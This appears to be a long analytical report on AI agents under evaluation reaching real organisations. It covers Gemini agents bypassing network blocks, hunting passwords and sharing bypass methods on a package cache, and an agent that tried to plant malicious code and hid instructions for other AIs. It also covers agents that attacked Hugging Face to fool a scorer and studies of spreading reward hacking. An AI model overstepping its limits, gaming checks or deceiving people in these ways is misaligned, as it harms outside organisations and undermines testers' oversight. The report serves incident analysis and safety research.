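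The main argument for leaving agents' internet access on is that it makes the test more realistic. People who use agents mostly let them search the web, and an agent that can reach only one website may behave differently or guess that it is in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the open internet access in AISI's July test was standard in the institute's cyber testing at the time but no longer is. In nine of the test's 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside its intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

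So Trajectory Labs was not unusual in starting with an open connection. It is harder to see why the company left the connection open after its agents had attacked a real organisation and then reached it again. AISI's report on its own incident had been public since 4 August. Realism was also a weaker reason for an open connection by then, because the testers had already replaced the one website the task was about with a copy.

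### Whether the agents knew they were breaking a rule

凤凰网 quotes none of the reasoning the agents wrote as they went round each restriction, which would be the most direct evidence. It reports that some agents realised they were visiting a copy and then looked for the live website's address. The testers couldn't tell what an agent had realised from network logs alone, so they had probably read something the agents wrote.

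But an agent can recognise a copy without realising that it is supposed to stay off the original. It might take the copy for an old mirror of the site or a network fault, in which case the official website is the obvious place to look for official answers. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the testers told the agents to stay off the live website. If they didn't, the agents could infer the rule only from the obstacles they met.

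The obstacles probably differed in how clearly they showed that someone had closed the site to the agents on purpose. The redirect gives no sign of refusal, since a page appears as expected. A blocked address often looks like a server that has gone down, because the request gets no reply. A proxy is more likely to return an explicit refusal, so the agent that turned to the page reader had the best chance of knowing that the block was deliberate. Even so, a well-meaning agent might try a page reader whenever a page fails to load. To settle the matter, Trajectory Labs would need to publish the error message the agent received and what it wrote next.

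### Reading pages and trying to break in

凤凰网 describes agents reconnecting to Epoch AI's live systems, regaining access to its pages and obtaining the website's content. Anyone can open those pages without a password. Agents that did no more than this broke the testers' restriction and went somewhere the two organisations had agreed to leave alone, but they did not attack Epoch AI. The search for administrators' passwords in the first stage was an attempt to break in, though it failed.

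The returning agents may have done more than read pages. In its summary, Epoch AI lists probing and impersonation for the three October events without saying which events involved them. Agents that reconnected directly could have sent the live website the same kinds of requests as before.

An agent can do less with a page reader, since most only fetch pages and can't fill in a login form. But a web address can carry text that a website passes to its database, so a service that opens any address it receives could also deliver an attack. Besides the agents' use of the web security service, Cable and colleagues found three attempts to hack public data providers, including one on an Australian government website.

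In their later report on government websites, Cable and colleagues separate the two failed hacking attempts from a larger group of aggressive tactics "short of hacking". In those cases, agents used sites in ways the owners hadn't intended and sometimes broke explicit usage policies. On the available evidence, the October agent's use of the page reader belongs in that group. The agent retrieved pages that Epoch AI publishes for everyone, looking for answers that those pages did not contain.

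## Agents exchange methods and are moved to an isolated environment

According to 凤凰网, the agents used a package cache like a message board to share ways to get past security restrictions and exploit vulnerabilities.

### The message board

Agents that write code need ready-made software components, which testers often supply from a package cache. OpenAI disables internet access for some of its tests, and says it gave its agents a package service on its own network to install software from.

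Agents can use the cache as a message board if they can write to it as well as read from it, because one agent can leave a file that another finds and reads. A shared cache may also reveal to an agent that others are present, because it can hold packages that the agent never requested. 凤凰网 doesn't explain how the October agents discovered each other or what form their messages took.

GeekWeek credits Trajectory Labs' researchers with finding the board. 凤凰网 attributes the discovery to technical analysis, which suggests that the researchers found it later in the records. Neither gives a date or says how many agents used the board. At least two agents used it, because one tried a method that another had posted. That method was for a weakened version of Epoch AI's website, so the agents were probably using the board after the move to the local copy, though they may have started earlier.

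*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had already coordinated their July attack on Hugging Face on a much larger board of this kind, where about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) pointed out on 28 August that those agents had used a package cache. This gave Trajectory Labs more than seven weeks' public warning before its agents first probed Epoch AI's website.

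It is less clear that the agents broke a rule by setting up a board. OpenAI says it intends most of its test agents to stay isolated from one another. Trajectory Labs may have intended the same, but neither press account mentions an instruction not to communicate. People who work on the same problem often leave each other notes, and this board is worrying because of what the agents wrote on it.

### Credentials from the weakened website

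In one example reported by 凤凰网, an agent posted a way around the security restrictions on a deliberately vulnerable version of Epoch AI's website. Another agent used the post to obtain credentials, then opened pages with them.

The credentials almost certainly came from the test copy. 凤凰网 says that someone made this version vulnerable on purpose, which Epoch AI would be very unlikely to do to its live website, and Epoch AI says that the agents accessed no private data in any of the three October events. But 凤凰网 doesn't say outright who planted the flaw, whose machine hosted the site or what the credentials were. The credentials were probably invented for the test, in which case they wouldn't have worked anywhere else.

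This is still the only reported case in which the agents broke in. On the weakened copy, an agent obtained credentials that nobody had given it and used them. On the live website, the agents' search for administrators' passwords failed, and their later returns may have involved only public pages. The break-in is also the only reported case of two agents completing an attack together, though this doesn't show that the second agent needed the help. It might have found the flaw by itself an hour later, particularly as the testers had presumably made it easy to find.

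Whether the second agent thought the site was real matters more. Security trainers often build vulnerable websites for people to practise on, and there is nothing wrong with breaking into one. Some of the agents had already recognised that the local site was a copy. If this agent had too, it may have taken the flaw for part of an exercise. If it thought it was on the real website, it was willing to use stolen credentials against a real organisation. 凤凰网 doesn't quote the post or the second agent's reasoning, so there is no way to tell which it believed.

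Some agents also tried to get past CAPTCHAs. 凤凰网 doesn't say which sites these were on or whether any attempt worked. Agents that browse the web run into CAPTCHAs on ordinary pages, and other models also try to get past them. A 14 October post in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a series on agents' activity on the public internet, describes models from MiniMax, GLM and Grok trying to bypass bot checks during benchmark runs. Its writer could not establish that any of them had succeeded. Unlike a redirect or a dead address, a CAPTCHA is a clear sign that the site's owner wants a human visitor.

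### Why 40 agents are not 40 observations

A tester who runs 40 separate agents can treat them somewhat like 40 coin tosses, but only if no agent affects another. If ten of them break a rule, the model's rate of breaking it under those conditions is probably near 25%.

Suppose an agent working alone has a 5% chance of thinking of a particular attack. If 40 agents work separately, the tester would expect about two to try it. If they share a message board, there is an 87% chance that at least one thinks of the attack, and once that agent posts the method, all 40 may use it. The tester could then count 40 attackers, even though the model rarely comes up with the attack by itself. There is also a 13% chance that no agent thinks of it, and the same experiment would then produce no attackers.

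Statisticians often describe this loss of information with an effective sample size. For 40 agents it is 40 / (1 + 39*r*), where *r* is the correlation between any two agents' behaviour, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always do the same thing. The 40 agents are equivalent to about eight independent agents if *r* is 0.1, and to about two if it is 0.5. Nobody has published a correlation for the October agents, and it would have differed between kinds of behaviour.

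The board may also have linked one round of the experiment to the next, because a note in the cache can outlast the agent that wrote it. If Trajectory Labs started new agents after each restriction without emptying the cache, the new agents could have begun with their predecessors' methods. Agents that seem to have found their own way back to the live website might then have copied a single agent's discovery.

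Trajectory Labs could recover some of the lost information from its records, which should show when each agent first read the board. Anything an agent did before then came from the model, the prompt and whatever it had found online. Neither press account separates what agents did before reading the board from what they did after. For now, the number of agents that did something is weak evidence of how often a lone Gemini agent would do it, though even one case shows that the model can do it.

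### Vaid's experiments on how cheating spreads

The month after the incident, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how much agents affect each other. Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing its design, sample size and predictions before running it.

The tasks were programming problems from ImpossibleBench, each with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told the agents not to bypass the tests or write code for specific test cases, and to write "ABORT" and explain why if they could not do the task. In the team experiments, an agent could also open a file that showed its teammates' earlier code. The file usually marked code as accepted if it had passed the visible tests and rejected if it had not, so the code marked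 as accepted was code that cheated.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Empty team file, with a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| Unmarked code from six neighbours in a network of 256, none of them cheating | 2% |
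| The same, with at least one neighbour cheating | 44% |

The figures come from several experiments with gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, so small differences between rows may not mean much. The large differences are hard to dismiss because in many of the experiments Vaid planted the cheat and changed one feature at a time. Acceptance had a strong effect. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But many agents copied cheats that were unmarked or marked as rejected, which suggests that they were also learning a method. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, and the agents could see in their teammate's code a solution that passed.

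The October board most closely resembles the unmarked condition, since no grader was approving the agents' posts. In one of Vaid's experiments without marks, 54 of 84 agents (64%) still cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. Agents on the October board could also confirm that a posted method worked by using it to get into the weakened website.

Vaid did not test Gemini, which makes the results harder to apply here. Exposure raised cheating in every OpenAI model in the study, though by different amounts, and in two small open models. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, found a similar result in a small check. He planted an approved cheat in a project and ran Anthropic's Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the cheat, though none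 removed it either. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, because Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

Google DeepMind's study of 100 agents is closer in this respect because it also used Gemini models. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that the agents were working on 71 mathematical conjectures and that one agent found a way to trick the grader. The trick spread in 27 minutes. The agents were told not to cheat, but 14% did, far fewer than in Vaid's teams. About a quarter of the 100 reported the cheating.

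Such reports can reduce cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one teammate's cheat that wasn't marked as accepted. That fell to 12 of 80 when an honest agent had posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 after two warnings. A warning was much less effective when the file marked the cheat as accepted. Neither 凤凰网 nor GeekWeek mentions a warning on the October board, but a journalist summarising an attack might easily leave out an agent that objected to it.

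In Vaid's results on new tasks, agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, only slightly above the 32% in its own comparison group. So notes may spread a particular trick better than a willingness to cheat. In October, however, the agents didn't have to apply the notes to a new problem, because they were all after the same answers on the same website.

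The study makes it plausible that the board increased the number of October agents that broke in or got round restrictions, but it doesn't show by how much. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule and could give up. The October agents were ordered never to stop, and neither press account mentions a rule, so they may have needed less encouragement from one another.

### The isolated environment

For the last round, Trajectory Labs moved the agents to an isolated environment to see whether they would behave differently. The agents had no internet access, so they could not reach Epoch AI or anyone else. The environment contained a simulated network control, the kind of device that decides which connections to allow. 凤凰网 reports that the agents tried to switch it off to lift the restrictions on their connection. GeekWeek also mentions attempts to disable blocks, and refers to isolated environments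 in the plural, so there may have been more than one.

The control was a decoy that blocked no real connection, so switching it off would not have connected the agents to anything. Neither account says whether any agent managed to switch it off, how many tried, or whether the agents still had the original task and the order never to give up.

On the live website, the agents had bypassed the testers' restrictions without changing them, by using another address or a page reader. In the isolated environment, they attacked the restriction itself, which could not have been tested safely on the live website. This is potentially more serious, because the same act in a company's network could remove a protection for every other machine that relies on it. The agents also tried to get an open connection when they had none, which weakens the explanation that they misbehaved only because Trajectory Labs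 had left them one.

But an agent with a broken connection may just be trying to repair it. Programmers check and change network settings when a download fails, and they expect a coding agent to do the same. Whether this was tampering or troubleshooting depends on what the agents could see. If a notice on the control said that the testers had blocked access on purpose, an agent that tried to switch it off was knowingly overriding them. The attempt is much weaker evidence of tampering if the control looked like an ordinary setting. Neither account describes how the control appeared to the agents.

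The agents may also have recognized the simulation, as some had realized that the website was a copy. An agent that knows a control is fake has less reason to respect it. This is a persistent problem with isolated tests, because they are safe only if nothing in them is real, and agents may notice that.

The message board could have affected the last round too. Agents without internet access still need software, so Trajectory Labs would have had good reason to copy the package cache into the isolated environment. If it did so without clearing the cache, the agents there could have read earlier agents' messages about getting round restrictions, and the round would be a poor test of what Gemini agents do in isolation. A fresh cache for each agent would have prevented this, but 凤凰网 doesn't say what Trajectory Labs provided.

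### The suspension of testing

On Monday 2 November, Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests, apparently not just the Gemini experiment. GeekWeek reports that the decision followed a series of unauthorised actions, including the attempts to disable blocks in isolated environments.

If the first attack came on 20 October, Trajectory Labs kept testing for about twelve days after notifying Epoch AI. It stopped only after a round in which the agents could not have harmed anyone outside. Perhaps the attempts on the network control alarmed the researchers more than the earlier incidents had, or perhaps they reviewed the experiment only after finishing it. GeekWeek doesn't report the company's conditions for resuming.

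## How the incident was disclosed and reported

Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs had each published an account of the incident by 17 November 2026. That was four weeks after the first attack, if the first attack was on 20 October. The press stories seem to be based entirely on these two accounts, and none of them quotes an interview with anyone involved.

### The two disclosures

Epoch AI's incident report was online by 14 November, signed by the whole team with no individual names. Its title describes "attempted exploits", meaning attempts to use flaws in a system against its owner. In the summary, Epoch AI gives the number of events, names Trajectory Labs and says that the agents got no private data. Neither the title nor the summary mentions Google or Gemini, which was prudent because, according to GeekWeek, Epoch AI had not independently verified which models the agents ran on.

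The title also calls the experiment a "third-party" evaluation, which normally means that someone other than the model's developer ran it. Developers often pay for such tests, so a reader could assume that Google ordered this one. 凤凰网 doesn't mention a client.

Trajectory Labs' account was public by 17 November, when 凤凰网 summarised it. 凤凰网 refers to both a report and a blog post, which may be the same document. The account covers the task, the order never to stop, each restriction and the last round in isolation. In it, the company also admits faults in its testing and advises other testers on precautions. Trajectory Labs could hardly have kept the incident secret once Epoch AI knew about it, but it could have published much less detail.

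| | Epoch AI | Trajectory Labs, as 凤凰网 reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Online by | 14 November | 17 November |
| Period covered | Three events in October | The whole experiment, including the isolated round |
| Model | Not independently verified | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Private data | None accessed | No statement |
| Instructions to the agents | Not in the summary | Never to stop or give up; no order to break in or pose as staff |

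The differences mostly follow from what each organisation could see. Epoch AI had its server's records, while Trajectory Labs had the prompt and the agents' own records. Trajectory Labs also had more to lose, and it benefits from saying that it never ordered a break-in. Others could check that statement if Trajectory Labs published the full prompt. 凤凰网 doesn't mention a published prompt or any transcripts.

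IT Home, rather than the company, may have left out the statement on private data. The two accounts don't contradict each other on this point, but anyone who read only the Chinese story would not learn that the attack on the live website had failed.

Four weeks was a moderate delay by the standards of 2026. AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after its agents' unsanctioned activity ended. OpenAI seems to have known for many months, without disclosing it, that its agents had taken over a German wiki, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026).

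### Google's response

Google does not appear to have commented publicly on the October incident. 凤凰网 carries no statement from the company and doesn't mention asking for one. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because only Google and Trajectory Labs could confirm from their own records which model the agents used. Google could also say whether its monitoring of customers' accounts detected anything while the agents were probing the website.

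Google said more about an earlier incident, but only after a newspaper asked. In May, during a test run by the security company Irregular, Gemini guessed login details and got into the websites of three real companies. The public learned of it in September. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had until then been one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse.

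Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) summarises the explanation Google gave The Verge and the Wall Street Journal. Google said it had not disclosed the incident because it did not consider it an example of misalignment. It described the incident as "mistaken identity", saying that the model took the websites for part of the test and stopped in all three cases. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model had "acted appropriately".

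Google would find it hard to reuse that defence for October. The agents were looking for answers to FrontierMath questions, so Epoch AI's website was the obvious place to look, and some agents recognised the copy and looked for the original. Google could instead argue that the order never to stop caused the agents' behaviour, or that customers are responsible for agents they run themselves. Its September explanation of the May incident suggests that it discloses an incident only if it judges that the model was misaligned. But its silence about October is weak evidence that it again judged the model not to be misaligned, since it may think that Trajectory Labs should report the incident.

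### The press coverage

The first stories came out in China on the evening of 17 November. IT Home's story appeared on the ifeng portal through Dafeng Hao, a service where outside publishers post their own material. According to a notice under the story, the portal only provides storage, so any checking was up to IT Home.

About a minute earlier, DoNews had posted a one-paragraph item labelled as machine-generated and for reference only. It doesn't mention the agents' impossible task, so the administrators' passwords look like the agents' goal, when they were probably a means of getting the answers.

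GeekWeek's story, by Krzysztof Sulikowski, was online in Poland by the next morning. It can't be just a translation of IT Home's, because it includes the suspension of testing on 2 November and Epoch AI's caveat about the models, which are both missing from 凤凰网. Sulikowski refers to published "reports" in the plural, so he probably used both disclosures or an article that summarised them. So where the Polish and Chinese stories agree, as they do on the task, the order never to stop and the message board, those details are very probably in the disclosures.

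Tróia's Portuguese story came out on 18 November. No English-language press story seems to have followed, although Epoch AI published its report in English and the AI Incident Database has an English entry. The Wall Street Journal, The Verge and Axios all covered the May incident. One likely reason for the difference is that Gemini got into three companies' websites in May and Google kept quiet about it, whereas in October the attack on the live website failed and the tester admitted it.

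| Account | Impossible task | Order never to stop | No private data accessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's summary | No | No | Yes |
| 凤凰网 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DoNews | No | Yes | No |
| GeekWeek | Yes | Yes, but not in its opening summary | Not in its headlines or opening summary |

All the press headlines name Gemini, and none mentions Trajectory Labs, the tester, or the order never to stop. Epoch AI's summary names Trajectory Labs but not the model. The headlines therefore emphasize the model's identity, the one fact Epoch AI had not been able to confirm, and anyone who read only the headlines would have thought the story was about Google.

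### How accurate the headlines were

GeekWeek gave its article three headlines, one each for the page, search results and social media. Two of them open with the claim that Gemini got out of control. The Polish idiom is close to "got out of hand" and doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini escaped. IT Home's headline uses a similar expression to describe the safety test, not the model.

IT Home's version is easier to defend. Agents returned to the live website after the testers had tried to keep them off it, so the testers did lose control of where the agents went. But they could still stop the agents. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November, and no agent is reported to have resisted. GeekWeek goes further and says agents escaped from the test environment, though the ones that reached Epoch AI had internet access all along. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose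 gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* warns against confusing behaviour outside a test's scope with escape from a sandbox, and notes that the year's incidents include both.

The claim that the agents acted on their own initiative is partly right. IT Home's headline uses a Chinese word for doing something without permission, which is accurate because Epoch AI had not agreed to any of it. GeekWeek writes that the programs got round the network blocks by themselves, which is consistent with Trajectory Labs' account that nobody told the agents to break in, though some had help from other agents' posts. But the agents did not choose the task or decide never to give up on it. GeekWeek's introduction says that the impossible task prompted the attacks, but its headlines leave this out.

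The phrase "tried to steal data", from GeekWeek's social media headline, is more accurate. The agents looked for passwords and evaluation logs that Epoch AI keeps private, and the attempt failed. DoNews also writes of attempted theft, while IT Home uses the milder "obtain". But "steal" suggests the agents wanted the data for its own sake, when they had been told to find answers and were looking where answers might be.

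GeekWeek's headline also claims that an agent will do anything to achieve its goal, which nothing in the experiment supports. The reported methods include probing, false identities and ways round network restrictions. These are serious, but there are many worse things that no agent is reported to have tried. A picture caption in the same article phrases a similar claim as a question, which would have been more appropriate for the headline too.

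### The word "rogue"

By the October tests, English-speaking writers had been arguing for weeks about whether to call such agents "rogue". In a Techdirt article of 9 September, Glyn Moody called the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good clickbait headlines but obscures many important issues. The word may lead readers to blame the agent as if it were a disobedient employee, and to forget to ask who gave it an internet connection.

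Other writers used wording that refers to the people running the tests. Willison wrote in August that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", which presents the tester as the attacker, and he files such cases on his blog under "accidental cyberattacks". AISI itself describes actions beyond the scope of its testing parameters. "Accidental" is fair to the testers, who didn't intend an attack, but the October agents deliberately looked for administrators' passwords. "Beyond the scope" is accurate but so broad that it could also describe an agent that downloads the wrong file.

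The best argument for "rogue" is probably the term "rogue trader". A rogue trader shares the bank's goal of profit but pursues it by methods the bank has forbidden or would forbid if it knew. The October incident was similar, because the tester supplied the aim and the agents chose the means. The word also doesn't excuse the employer. When Nick Leeson's trades brought down Barings Bank in 1995, people called him a rogue trader and still blamed the bank's managers for failing to supervise him. "Rogue" is also less anthropomorphic than Moody suggests, since English speakers talk about rogue waves without imagining that the sea has a mind.

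People who write about AI risk also use "rogue AI" in a much stronger sense, to mean a system that has escaped human control and pursues its own goals. The October agents don't fit that description on the available evidence. They were pursuing the goal they had been given, as persistently as they had been ordered to. A headline has no room to explain which sense the writer means, and many readers will think of the stronger one.

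Even people who see the problem with the word "rogue" find it hard to avoid. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, put it in quotation marks when it reported OpenAI agents' activity on its sites, but Willison, introducing that statement on his blog in October, wrote of "rogue agent swarms" without quotation marks around the word. Accounts that avoid the word can still be inaccurate. Moody's article describes all three of the year's major incidents up to then as agents evading containment in their sandboxes, but one of the three was AISI's, and ComplexDiscovery reports that AISI found no model had escaped its sandbox.

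Epoch AI's title uses none of these labels and is more accurate than GeekWeek's headline, though duller. "Attempted exploits" describes what the agents did and identifies it as an attempt, and "during a third-party alignment evaluation" shows that somebody was running them.

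## Three earlier tests in which agents reached real organisations

In at least three well-documented cases in 2026, agents under test reached real organisations before any agent probed Epoch AI's website. All three were cybersecurity tests in which the testers had told the agents to break into something, and the agents went on to attack systems or people outside the exercise. The comparison with the October test is imperfect, because Trajectory Labs had asked its agents only for answers to mathematics problems. But the two July cases are much better documented than the October one, and in one of them independent investigators read the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked.

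### Irregular's test of Gemini, May 2026

The security company Irregular was running Gemini through a capture-the-flag exercise, a common form of hacking practice in which the player has to break into a system and retrieve hidden information. According to Sabin, the target was software run by an invented company inside a test environment. But the invented company had the same name as a real one, and the environment had a working internet connection, which Irregular says it did not intend.

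Gemini guessed passwords for a real company's protected system until one worked. It got into two other companies' systems with login details it found in public repositories, where programmers share code. Neither method takes much skill, and people often publish passwords by accident along with their code. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) points out that Google has named neither the companies nor the version of Gemini. Outsiders therefore can't tell how closely that model is related to Argon, which Google launched about four months later.

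Google attributes the break-ins to mistaken identity. *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Kitson, 2026) quotes the company as saying that Gemini entered websites "it thought were part of the test". This explanation fits the first break-in well, because Gemini had been told to break into a company of a certain name and found a real one with that name. It fits the other two less obviously, because neither Sabin nor TechSpot reports that those companies' names matched anything in the exercise. The model may have treated the leaked passwords as planted clues, which designers of such exercises sometimes leave. But an agent that reasons this way could treat almost any weakness it finds online as part of the exercise.

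The most reassuring part of Google's account is that Gemini stopped once it realised that the targets were real, but Google has not published the records that would confirm this. It would help to know how Gemini realised it and how long it had been inside the systems by then. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that the model reportedly retrieved no information from the systems it entered. This is consistent with Gemini stopping early, but also with it searching the systems and finding nothing useful.

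Irregular had meant isolation to be the main safeguard. The press accounts don't mention whether Google's own filters against hacking were switched on. A source familiar with the matter gave Sabin a more complicated explanation for the open connection. The source said the AI developers and Irregular had never fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for the tests, which typically ran with internet access, and had different ideas of how the tests would work. If that is right, the open connection resulted more from each company thinking the other had dealt with it than from one engineer's mistake.

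Nobody seems to have noticed the break-ins for about two months. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to search its own testing records. Anthropic found that its models had broken into real companies three times during Irregular's tests. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), neither Anthropic nor the companies had known about these break-ins, and Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular says it notified all the "relevant labs" in late July. So Google probably learned what Gemini had done because Anthropic had searched its records. Google contacted the affected companies but did not announce the break-ins.

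Meta's model also reached the internet during one of Irregular's tests and got into an outside service. Irregular told Sabin that the same security issues caused the Gemini break-ins and the similar incidents with other developers' models. This suggests that the cause was the test more than anything specific to Gemini, because models from at least three developers broke into real systems when given a hacking exercise and an open connection. Irregular says it has since fixed all the known problems on its side.

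### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber test, July 2026

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks it uses to measure how well a model can attack computer systems. It tested seven models on them in 122 runs. The agents worked on virtual machines that separated them from the rest of AISI's systems, and none tried to break out. But AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker can do. It had also arranged for the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block help with hacking, to be switched off. AISI says it had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

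It found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. They were very unevenly distributed.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between Mythos 5 and the others is large, but most of the 17 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort rather than separate decisions to misbehave. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, offering to work with others on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up, which later agents found and followed. This arrangement was cruder than the October agents' package cache and more public, since anyone browsing GitHub could have read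 the messages.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code, and planted hidden instructions where it thought other AI systems might pick them up.

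None of the serious attempts worked. A human maintainer refused the malicious change, and a member of the public who received suspicious code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI concedes that several attempts came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on somebody being careful. The open-source maintainer had no warning, unlike Epoch AI's staff, who were reading a hotline built for agents and were on guard against the October impostors.

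In a number of runs, an error in AISI's prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking, but that this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. No one had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloads. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training, meaning training to behave as people intend, would not need these instructions.

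The activity began on 25 July. AISI detected it on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. The detection was partly luck, because it came from the institute's general security monitoring and nobody had built a system to watch this test as it ran. An agent that deceived people over an ordinary connection might have gone on for longer.

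AISI temporarily shut off internal access to its most capable models and began auditing its past tests for similar behaviour. It also started building tighter network controls into its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an agent's action as it happens. It planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

AISI could not establish in August when the Mythos 5 agent had understood that it was dealing with real people, and the evidence in its records was mixed. The timing matters because a cyber range is simulated, and an agent that believes the whole world is part of the range may see no difference between tricking a simulated maintainer and tricking a real one. Google's account of Gemini in May relies on the same idea.

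### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, also began with a test of hacking ability. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string of text called the flag. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

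OpenAI had not given these agents internet access and intended each to work alone, but they could install software from Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package service. Most of the protections on OpenAI's public products were absent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that its cyber classifiers were off and that the monitors it uses elsewhere to read models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

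The agents got out in stages. On 8 July some of them found that Artifactory could make internet requests on their behalf, and one set up the message board on it. The next day, agents took over someone else's program running on the cloud platform Modal, which gave them a more convenient base with full internet access. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login details exposed online. On 11 July agents used previously unknown flaws to read files on Hugging Face's servers and then run their own commands there. Hundreds of others abandoned what they were doing to join in. Over the next day they spread through much of the company's infrastructure.

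About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board took part in the attack. When it began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined in.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how to fool the scorer, the program that marks the work. The agents already had the answers, because they had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of setting up the board. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked.

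The investigators had AI agents read the records of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour, and label every motive they could find.

| Motive | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
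| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Many agents had several motives. When the AI reader picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and the two categories can overlap because an earlier agent's record might also show how its work had been marked.

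The agents broke into another company to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include. That version checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks days earlier by submitting the one they had calculated.

Impossible tasks were a major cause of this. ExploitGym estimates that the intended flaw cannot be exploited in about 30–40% of its target programs, and the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been assigned one of these. An agent that cannot make progress on its assigned program starts looking for other versions of the software or for hints online. These agents had no internet access, so their search led them to Artifactory, where they noticed traces of each other.

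OpenAI's figures support this. Before the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22% of the benchmark), yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some of this is a selection effect, since an agent that solves its task finishes and has no reason to ask for help. But the figures do show that the agents using the board were overwhelmingly ones that were stuck.

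These two sets of numbers are not quite consistent. If 30–40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended route, that is about 270 to 360 tasks, considerably more than 198. The estimate may be too high, or some of OpenAI's earlier "correct" answers may also have come from shortcuts, which a scorer that checked only the flag would have accepted.

The October test deliberately set an impossible task, whereas OpenAI's impossible tasks were accidental. In both cases, the agents had no obvious way to stop and still get credit. OpenAI lists difficult tasks with no safe way to stop among the main causes, and has since been developing training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task, asking about it or stopping. But OpenAI's agents kept going even though nobody had ordered them never to stop. This weakens the argument that Trajectory Labs' instructions in capital letters were needed to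 produce such persistence, although OpenAI's unreleased model was unusually persistent and may not be a good guide to Gemini.

### What the agents knew and whom they deceived

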